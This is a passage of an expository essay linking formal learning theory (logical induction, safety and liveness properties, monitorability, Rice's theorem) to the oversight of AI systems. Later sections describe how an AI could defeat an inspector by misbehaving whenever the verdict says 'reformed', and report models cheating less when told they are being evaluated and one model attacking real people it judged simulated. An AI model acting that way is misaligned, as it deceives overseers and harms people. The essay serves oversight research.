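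Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, provided that traders' orders vary continuously with the prices. Without this condition, a trader could buy the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, so no price would stop the trading. With continuous orders, the price of the nth day's version of this sentence tends to 50 cents.

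### What the prices converge to

The main limit theorems are proved by showing how a trader could profit if they failed. The price of every sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying it low and selling it high. The limit prices are also coherent, meaning that they are 1 for sentences that the axioms prove and 0 for sentences that they refute, and that if A and B are incompatible, the limit price of "A or B" is the sum of their limit prices.

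A program could achieve limits of 1 for theorems and 0 for refutable sentences just by waiting for proofs, but a logical inductor can anticipate the proofs. If an efficient program can write down a sequence of theorems, the probability the inductor assigns to the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, however long the theorem's proof is. So if an efficient program generates a sequence of programs that all halt, the probability assigned to "the nth program halts" on day n tends to 1, even if running the nth program would take far longer than n days.

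Limit prices can also be used to predict observations. If the language has symbols for an infinite sequence of bits that the axioms don't constrain, then for every finite sequence x, the limit price of the sentence "the bits begin with x" is at least a fixed fraction of the Solomonoff prior M(x). Like M's predictions, limit prices are limit computable, but no program can approximate them all from below.

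The theorems put no bound on how soon any of this happens. The market is still a logical inductor if every price on day 23 is set to 0. Salmon's objection that convergence permits any behaviour in the short run therefore applies here too. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical because it uses resources inefficiently and does not select which questions to work on.

### One true sentence that has no proof

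If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is true, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that the axioms cannot prove it. The simple rule outputs "true" at the first step and never changes its answer. The probability that a logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic assigns to the sentence converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1.

The price cannot tend to 0, because a trader with $1 could then exploit the market. The trader would buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on, so it would collect an unlimited number of shares without ever spending more than $1. The axioms do not refute the sentence, so there would always be a world in which every share was worth $1. Applying the same strategy to the negation shows that the price cannot tend to 1.

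The theorem prover can never rule out worlds in which Peano arithmetic has a contradiction whose proof has a "nonstandard" length, greater than 1, 2, 3 and every other ordinary number. Such worlds don't affect the simple rule, because it depends only on what happens when the program runs. In Kelly's terms, the market's prices gradually refute a Π1 sentence, since they tend to 0 exactly when it is false, but they do not verify it.

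The market does better on finite versions of the question. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price of "there is no contradiction with a proof of at most f(n) symbols" on day n tends to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that a program could achieve this by assuming consistency until it found a contradiction, but if the theory were inconsistent, finding one could take an extremely long time. By contrast, if an efficient program lists inconsistent theories, a logical inductor's price for "the nth theory is consistent" on day n tends to 0.

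The market's prices also reflect relations between sentences before anyone has settled the sentences themselves. Suppose two programs compute the same distant digit of π, and one halts exactly when the digit is even, the other exactly when it is odd. The simple rule outputs "never halts" for both until one halts, although exactly one of these answers is true. For an efficiently generated sequence of such pairs, the prices of the two "never halts" sentences in the nth pair add to nearly 1 on day n, once n is large enough. If no efficient method can predict the digits, each price is close to 1/2.

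Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can assign probabilities that have coherent limits and tend to 1 on every true Π1 sentence. If a market's prices did both, they would also tend to 1 on every true Σ2 sentence, since each one follows from some true Π1 sentence.

Call a sentence's price "high" from the day it reaches 2/3 until it next falls to 1/3, and "low" otherwise. Let S be the sentence "from some day on, the price of S is always low". Because the price of S converges, it eventually stays low or stays high.

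- If it stays low, S is a true Σ2 sentence, so its price tends to 1 and becomes high.
- If it stays high, "from some day on, the price of S is always high" is a true Σ2 sentence that refutes S, so the price of S tends to 0 and becomes low.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no program can produce such prices. The simple rule avoids the problem because it does not judge Σ2 sentences.

### Paying out on sentences that nothing settles

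In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) object that logical induction depends on a chosen set of axioms without explaining why anyone should trust them, and that it ignores the quantifiers in sentences. They would like the reason for trusting good axioms to be that traders who rely on them make money. They therefore want a market that pays out according to the content of a sentence, without waiting for a proof.

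A share in a claim such as "Bob will die" can pay $1 when Bob dies, but no event settles a typical Σ2 sentence. Setting the payout on day t by checking only the numbers up to t can give the wrong answer. For example, "there is a number at least as large as every number" is false, but it passes the check every day because t is at least as large as every number up to t.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that if a market includes all Σ4 or all Π4 sentences, no computable payout can tend to $1 on every true sentence and to $0 on every false one. This is impossible even for Σ2 sentences, because rounding the payouts would decide these sentences in the limit.

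Their solution is to bet on a game based on one by the logician Jaakko Hintikka, in which a Verifier defends a sentence and a Falsifier attacks it. The moves follow the quantifiers from left to right. For "there is an x", the Verifier names a finite set of numbers and needs only one of them to work. For "for all x", the Falsifier names a finite set of possible counterexamples and also needs only one to work. Once no quantifiers remain, a calculation determines who wins $1. If the Verifier names 100 in the example above, the Falsifier can name 101 and win, because 100 is less than 101.

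A share in a sentence gives its owner the right to play as Verifier. Each trader is a program that decides what to buy and how to play. At the equilibrium price, traders buy equal numbers of shares in a sentence and its negation, and the owners play against each other.

According to the paper's main theorem, the price of a sentence tends to 1 if the Verifier has a computable strategy that beats every computable opponent, and to 0 if the Falsifier has one. For "Peano arithmetic is consistent", the Verifier has no moves and the Falsifier cannot name a contradiction, so the price should tend to 1, which agrees with the simple rule.

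But the theorem cannot be right as stated if a program sets the prices. For every Σ2 sentence, one side has a computable winning strategy. If "there is an x such that for all y ..." is true, some computable strategy for the Verifier has a correct x built in. If it is false, every x has a counterexample y, which the Falsifier can find by searching. By the theorem, the prices would then tend to 1 on all true Σ2 sentences and 0 on all false ones, which no program can achieve.

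The proof does not account for stalling. Players may pass to give themselves time to calculate, so a Falsifier with no counterexample can pass forever. The Verifier then never receives the dollar, and its money remains tied up in the share. A deadline would prevent stalling, but it would also defeat a Falsifier who needs a longer search to find a real counterexample. So the proof does not establish even that the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" tends to 1.

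With three quantifiers, there may be no computable winning strategy for either side. One example is the true sentence "for every program p, there is a number k such that p either halts within k steps or never halts". A computable winning strategy for the Verifier would bound the running time of every halting program, and so would solve the halting problem. The Falsifier has no winning strategy either, because a large enough k works for any finite set of programs.

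Peano arithmetic proves this sentence, so a logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic gives it a limit price of 1. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show only that its price in their market converges. They leave open what such prices mean, and note that the prices cannot all behave like ordinary probabilities. In particular, the price of "there is an x such that ..." need not be the limit of the prices of "there is an x up to n such that ..." as n grows.

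## Whether an AI system will ever do what it must not

Suppose a company uses an AI system to manage customers' files, and the system must never delete a file without permission. Engineers log everything it does. If the system ran forever, the log would be a data stream, so claims about the system's conduct have levels, just as claims about swans do.

"The system never makes an unauthorized deletion" is Borel Π1. One unauthorized deletion would refute it, but no finite log could verify it. "From some day on, the system makes no unauthorized deletions" is Σ2, because it means there are only finitely many. "There will always be another day without an unauthorized deletion" is Π2, because it requires infinitely many such days.

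These levels apply only if an engineer can tell from the log whether a deletion was unauthorized. If the rule were instead that the system must never deceive anyone, telling whether it had broken the rule could be harder than any problem in the hierarchy.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists use the same classification for programs that run indefinitely, such as operating systems. In 1977 Leslie Lamport distinguished *safety properties*, which require that something bad never happens, from *liveness properties*, which require that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave a precise definition of liveness and described both kinds of property in topological terms. It treats a property as a set of infinite sequences of program states, much as learning theorists treat a hypothesis as a set of data streams.

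A property is a safety property if every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation could satisfy it. Such a property is refutable with certainty, so the safety properties are the closed sets. One example is that two processes never use the same resource at the same time.

A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. No finite evidence can refute such a property. For example, "every request eventually receives an answer" is a liveness property because an unanswered request may still receive an answer later. The Σ2 and Π2 claims about the file system are also liveness properties, because the system could behave perfectly from tomorrow on, whatever it has done so far.

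"Safety" has a narrower meaning here than in "AI safety". Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, warn that a program can satisfy the requirement about shared resources by never letting any process use them. Similarly, an AI system can satisfy a requirement never to delete a file by refusing every request.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, in "the system deletes nothing before it gets permission, and it eventually gets permission", the first clause is a safety property and the second is a liveness property.

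For the general proof, let P be any property, and let C be the set of sequences along which the evidence never refutes P, which is closed. Let L consist of the sequences in P and those outside C, so that the intersection of C and L is P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning either has a continuation in P or has only continuations outside C, and both kinds belong to L. Finite evidence can therefore refute the safety part of a requirement but never the liveness part.

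Every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties, if there are at least two possible states. For example, one claim might be that the system never makes an unauthorized deletion, or from some time on it only idles. A second claim might be the same, but with "only writes to the log" in place of "only idles". No finite evidence can refute either claim. But the system cannot forever only idle and also only write to the log, so the two claims together imply that it never makes an unauthorized deletion, which finite evidence can refute. Grading the clauses of a specification one at a time can therefore make the whole specification look less testable than it is.

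### Reform, relapse and deadlines

Manna and Pnueli divide properties more finely, into classes that match the lower levels of the Borel hierarchy. They had in mind operating systems and programs that control industrial plants, but their definitions also apply to the file system.

| Class | Borel level | Example | What a method that reads the log can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Π1 | It never makes an unauthorized deletion | Refute with certainty |
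| Guarantee | Σ1 | It asks for permission at least once | Verify with certainty |
| Obligation | Finite combinations of Σ1 and Π1 | If it ever makes an unauthorized deletion, it reports one at some time | Decide in the limit, with a fixed bound on mind changes |
| Persistence | Σ2 | From some day on, it makes no unauthorized deletions | Verify in the limit |
| Recurrence | Π2 | There is always another day without one | Refute in the limit |
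| Reactivity | Finite combinations of Σ2 and Π2 | If users ask for reports infinitely often, it sends them infinitely often | Verify or refute gradually |

Small changes in a requirement can change its level. "A report eventually follows every unauthorized deletion" is Π2, because the system may have to report infinitely many deletions. "A report follows within 24 hours" is Π1, because one deletion left unreported for 24 hours refutes it. "There is some fixed time limit that the system always meets" is Σ2 if the limit is unspecified.

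Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, extend the classification to numerical measures such as response time. A single slower response refutes the claim that the longest response time is at most a given number. But no finite log can refute a claim that the long-run average is at most, or at least, a given number, because later responses can always change the average. So no finite log can prove that a company has broken a promise to keep its long-run average rate of harm low.

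### What a monitor can detect

Henzinger and his coauthors explain safety and liveness with an imaginary "ghost monitor", which watches a program run and tracks which verdicts are still possible. The monitor eventually rejects every false claim that a safety property holds, but it never rejects a claim that a liveness property holds.

A real monitor has to be a program. An early definition called a property *monitorable* if it is a safety property and some program can list all the finite beginnings that violate it. Such a property is Π1 in both the arithmetical and Borel hierarchies.

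A more popular definition requires only that every finite log have some continuation that would settle the question. "It never makes an unauthorized deletion" meets this condition, because a deletion could happen at any time and would settle the question. All obligation properties meet it too. "From some day on, it makes no unauthorized deletions" does not, because no finite log could settle it.

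In Belot's terms, this definition requires the streams on which the monitor never reaches a verdict to form a nowhere dense set. Such a set is topologically negligible, but it may contain exactly the streams that matter, which for "it never makes an unauthorized deletion" are the streams on which the system behaves well.

Companies often want a monitor to block a harmful action instead of reporting it afterwards. The early definition is too weak for this, because it lets a monitor detect a violation long after it happens, as Kelly and Schulte's program does with errors about arithmetic. Suppose the rule is that the system must never launch a program that will contact an outside server. Launching such a program already breaks the rule, but a monitor that can only run the program and wait may take years to detect this. To block the launch, the monitor needs a stricter rule that it can check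 at once, such as a list of approved programs.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses "monitorability" differently. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the term means how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. This depends on the system as well as on the requirement. A single deletion would refute the claim about the file system, but only if the log recorded it. Today's monitors are often AI models that review another model's actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties such monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than they expected.

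### Reading the code

Engineers can also inspect the system's program. Suppose, for simplicity, that the system is deterministic and receives no outside input. The code then determines the entire data stream, so every claim about the stream becomes Borel Δ1 for an ideal method that is given the code.

A computable method gains much less. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others do not, then no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. In the case of unauthorized deletions, one can write, for any program p, a system that runs p without touching any files and deletes one if and only if p halts. A program that could recognize all the systems that never delete a file would therefore solve the halting problem.

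The claims about reform and relapse remain hard in the same way. Suppose the system runs p on one input after another, deletes a file each day that p is still running, and has a clean day each time p halts. It has infinitely many clean days exactly when p halts on every input. No program can decide whether p does so, even in the limit. Knowing the code lowers the Borel levels of these claims to Δ1 but leaves their arithmetical levels at Π1, Σ2 and Π2.

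Outside input can raise a condition's complexity. "Whatever users type, the system never makes an unauthorized deletion" is still Π₁, because a program can search through all finite inputs for a violation. But "whatever users type, the system eventually stops making unauthorized deletions" quantifies over infinite sequences of input, which in general makes it a Π¹₁ condition, beyond the whole arithmetical hierarchy.

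Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure for all programs, but it does not stop engineers from proving that a particular program is safe, especially one they designed with a proof in mind. As Manna and Pnueli explain, the usual way to prove a safety property is to find an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For the file system, the invariant might be that every file in the deletion queue has a recorded permission. A proof of a liveness property typically uses a quantity that falls as the program gets closer to the required event and, like the ordinals that limit mind changes, cannot fall forever.

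Strictly speaking, the theorem also does not apply to a machine with a fixed amount of memory. Without outside input, such a machine must eventually repeat an earlier state, so a large enough computer could check everything it will ever do. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, too many to check one by one. A neural network contains far more than a kilobyte of learned numbers, and it does not come with an invariant, a property preserved at every step that could prove the network safe without checking each state.

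### Naming the sense of success

Kelly's book does not discuss the oversight of AI systems, so any conclusions about oversight derived from its methods need their own justification. Alignment theorists could borrow Kelly's practice of defining success before looking for a test.

Some proposed training methods come with a proof that a property such as honesty will hold in all but a small fraction ε of cases, and others limit the average error. As UK AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory* points out, neither guarantee rules out a single error, which could cause a disaster in a high-stakes setting.

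The requirement is that the system never make an unauthorized deletion, but a test without one supports only a low error rate. Suppose each task carries the same independent chance of an unauthorized deletion, and the system completes 10,000 test tasks without one. At 95% confidence, this shows only that the chance is below about 0.03% per task, which still allows about 300 deletions over a million tasks.

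This habit has already produced one exact result about AI, the theorem that detecting hallucinations in the limit is equivalent to identifying a language. The habit is not unique to learning theory, though. Manna and Pnueli recommend using their classes of properties as a checklist, so that engineers can ask, for each class, whether the system needs a property of that type and whether they have specified it.

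### The system as the demon

The demon argument may also apply here. Suppose an inspector has a rule meant to decide in the limit whether the file system has stopped making unauthorized deletions. The system could behave well until the inspector's verdict is "reformed", then delete one file, and repeat this forever. As with the swans, the inspector fails whether or not that verdict keeps returning.

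Randomizing the verdicts does not help the inspector. After each deletion, the system can wait until the inspector has almost certainly said "reformed" again before it makes the next one. If the inspector's method were reliable, each wait would end, so the system would keep deleting forever and, with probability one, the inspector would say "reformed" infinitely often.

In the swan example, the demon was only a way to describe a stream, because swans do not react to an ornithologist's conjectures. An AI system with access to the inspector's verdicts, or to a program that computes them, could carry out the demon's strategy itself. UK AISI's agenda describes a related worry, that a "deceptively misaligned" model might behave like an aligned one during training and pursue harmful goals once in use.

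Critics can object that a worst case proves little about real systems, because the argument shows that every inspector would fail on some system but doesn't show that training is likely to produce such a system. One reply is that even if the system has no harmful aim, some of its users may be searching for inputs that make it misbehave. UK AISI warns in its agenda that arguments about average behaviour offer little assurance against such attackers. Another reply is that anyone who wants to exclude the worst case should say which systems training can produce. That set would be a background assumption, and it might lower the problem's level. UK AISI also asks how the choice of training method affects what a model learns, but researchers do not yet have a theory that could supply this assumption.

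However long a system has gone without making an unauthorized deletion, its next action may be one. Hume's problem of induction already rules out certainty that the system will never make one, and the demon argument adds nothing to it. The argument is more informative about reform, because it shows that even unlimited observation and permission to change one's mind are not enough to settle whether the system will reform.

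### Assuming that tests and use belong to one stream

Background assumptions can make the problem easier. Suppose that if the file system ever makes an unauthorized deletion, it will make one within its first 10,000 tasks. The hypothesis that it never makes one then drops from Π1 to Δ1, and testing the system on those 10,000 tasks settles it. The calculation with the 0.03% limit used a weaker assumption, that an unauthorized deletion is equally likely on every task.

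Under both assumptions, testing and use are parts of one data stream. If the system can tell testing from use, the test log records only how it behaves in tests. Its behavior in use is then like Lin's ravens that nobody will ever observe, and no method that relies only on the test log can determine it, even in the limit.

A system can behave differently in tests than in use without any deception. MIRI, the institute whose researchers developed logical induction, gave an example in 2015. Bird and Layzell had used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit, and one solution turned part of the circuit board into a radio receiver that picked up a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board that left out radio signals would not have revealed this.

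Testers cannot take the one-stream assumption for granted, because current AI models often show signs of recognizing a test. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls the required property "evaluation invariance", meaning that a model behaves the same whether or not it believes someone is evaluating it. Anthropic's review of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic does not report how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour or in which direction.

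One experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The experiment used only one task, and peralice describes the findings as tentative.

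Mistakes in the other direction are also possible. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its test. In reconstructions of the incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

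Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model's reasoning shows that it thinks it is in a simulation. This is sound for refutation, because an attack during a test refutes "it never attacks anyone, in tests or in use" with certainty, whatever the model believed. But good behaviour during a test supports a claim about use only if the one-stream assumption holds.

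### Counting changes of verdict

Mind changes also have a counterpart in computer science. Manna and Pnueli grade obligation properties by how many clauses they contain, each of the form "either A never happens or B happens at some time". They show that each added clause makes new properties expressible.

A method for such a property can start with "true". Each clause can become false only once, when A happens before B, and then true again when B happens. So k clauses require at most 2k mind changes. Conversely, by the difference hierarchy, k clauses are enough to express any property that a method starting with "true" can decide with at most 2k mind changes.

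Manna and Pnueli also state that the obligation properties are exactly those that are both recurrence and persistence properties, that is, Borel Δ2. This is true of properties that a finite-state machine can recognize, but not in general. For example, suppose the file system makes its first unauthorized deletion on day t, and the question is whether the number of later unauthorized deletions, counting at most t of them, is even. A method may have to change its answer t times. Since t can be any number, no fixed number of clauses is enough to express this property.

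Counting mind changes is less useful for overseeing an AI system than it looks. The count gives both kinds of error the same weight, but wrongly trusting the system may do far more harm than wrongly distrusting it. As with the emeralds, a method that guarantees the fewest changes never predicts an unauthorized deletion before one has happened, so a cautious engineer who starts by predicting one risks an extra change.

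The engineer can avoid the extra change by withholding a verdict for as long as necessary. Meanwhile, the engineer can keep the system away from real files, because the theorem restricts only what the engineer may conjecture.

The claim that a system makes at most three unauthorized deletions is Π1, so a fourth unauthorized deletion would refute it. The weaker claim that it makes only finitely many is Σ2, and no finite record of the system's behavior can refute it. A regulator who wants to withdraw a licence on conclusive evidence should therefore set a maximum number of violations in advance.

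### Guarantees with a deadline

Most methods in formal learning theory have no deadline. An inspector who will be right about the file system eventually, perhaps after a million years, is of no use to the company. This objection affects the positive theorems much more than the negative ones, because if no method can answer a question with unlimited time, none can answer it by a deadline under the same assumptions and standard of success.

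MIRI made a broader case for setting practical limits aside when studying problems. It selected its research questions by asking what researchers could not solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", for example if they had a computer the size of Jupiter. It used chess as a precedent. Claude Shannon described in 1950 how a program could play perfectly in principle, and the computer Deep Blue beat a world champion 46 years later. Deep Blue relied on the same concepts as Shannon's perfect algorithm, such as searching a tree of possible moves, though it did not run the algorithm itself.

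Some commenters on MIRI's post thought that assuming unlimited computing power would direct attention to the wrong problems. One preferred Valiant-style guarantees, which specify how much data a system needs to have a high probability of making errors in only a small fraction of cases. Another replied that this model covers only supervised learning, in which the data come with correct answers, and leaves out how learning happens over time. Both limitations are serious for a system that acts.

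Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda for AI alignment aims at guarantees for agents that act, mainly by bounding an agent's regret, which is its loss compared with the best policy. A bound for a finite period answers the objection about deadlines. If an agent's regret over n steps is at most 10√n, its average regret over the first million steps is at most 0.01 per step, whereas a theorem about the limit would allow any amount of regret over that period.

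In its agenda, UK AISI cites Kosoy's work in calling for guarantees that apply to agents that can run on real hardware, not just to idealized ones based on Solomonoff induction. It lists as an open question whether there is a computable way to favour simple hypotheses that would let an agent plan optimally, and let researchers calculate its regret, in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the description.

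### Harm that comes before the evidence

Even an answer guaranteed by a deadline may come too late if the harm is permanent. The claim that a system never does X is refutable, but only by the system doing X. If X is deleting the only copy of a file, or something much worse, the inspector learns that the claim is false only after the harm is done.

One response is to prohibit an earlier, less harmful step. Suppose the file system has to place every file in a queue before deleting it. "It never queues a file without permission" is also Π1, but engineers can reverse the mistake that refutes it. This response works only if the system cannot delete a file without queueing it first. Manna and Pnueli also classify this kind of requirement, that one event never happens before another, as a safety property, and a deletion that bypasses the queue would refute it. Testing alone therefore faces the same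 difficulty with this requirement. Engineers can remove the difficulty by proving that the file store rejects any deletion that has not gone through the queue, which may be feasible because the file store is a small, ordinary program, not a neural network.

UK AISI's agenda raises the similar possibility of applying techniques from training to the actions a model is considering, before it takes any. An inspector could then find a prohibited proposal before anyone is harmed. The check must again finish before the action, and it fails if the model can cause harm without first making a recognizable proposal.

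Regret bounds also need some assumption about traps, such as the pit beyond AIXI's bridge. In 2019 Kosoy proved a regret bound for some environments with traps by letting the agent occasionally hand a decision to an adviser. The proof assumes that the adviser avoids the traps and has some chance of choosing the best action, and it covers only finitely many possible environments. In Kelly's terms, what the proof assumes about the adviser is the background assumption that makes the problem solvable. That assumption may be the hardest part to justify for a system that acts in ways its human advisers do not understand.

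### Contact between the two fields

Alignment theorists have had some direct contact with Kelly's work. The notes on Kelly's course that compare lucky first guesses to Gettier's puzzles belong to a LessWrong series, which also explains that verifiable claims are open sets, with the halting problem as an example. Logical induction and the theorem on hallucination detection both define success in the limit, as Gold and Putnam did. Kosoy's agenda and most of UK AISI's problems come from the other branch of learning theory, which measures error rates, regret and the amount of data a learner needs. Researchers can use that branch to work out how often a system will fail over a stated period, given assumptions about where its data come from. They can use Kelly's branch to show that, without such assumptions, some questions about the system's conduct have no reliable test.
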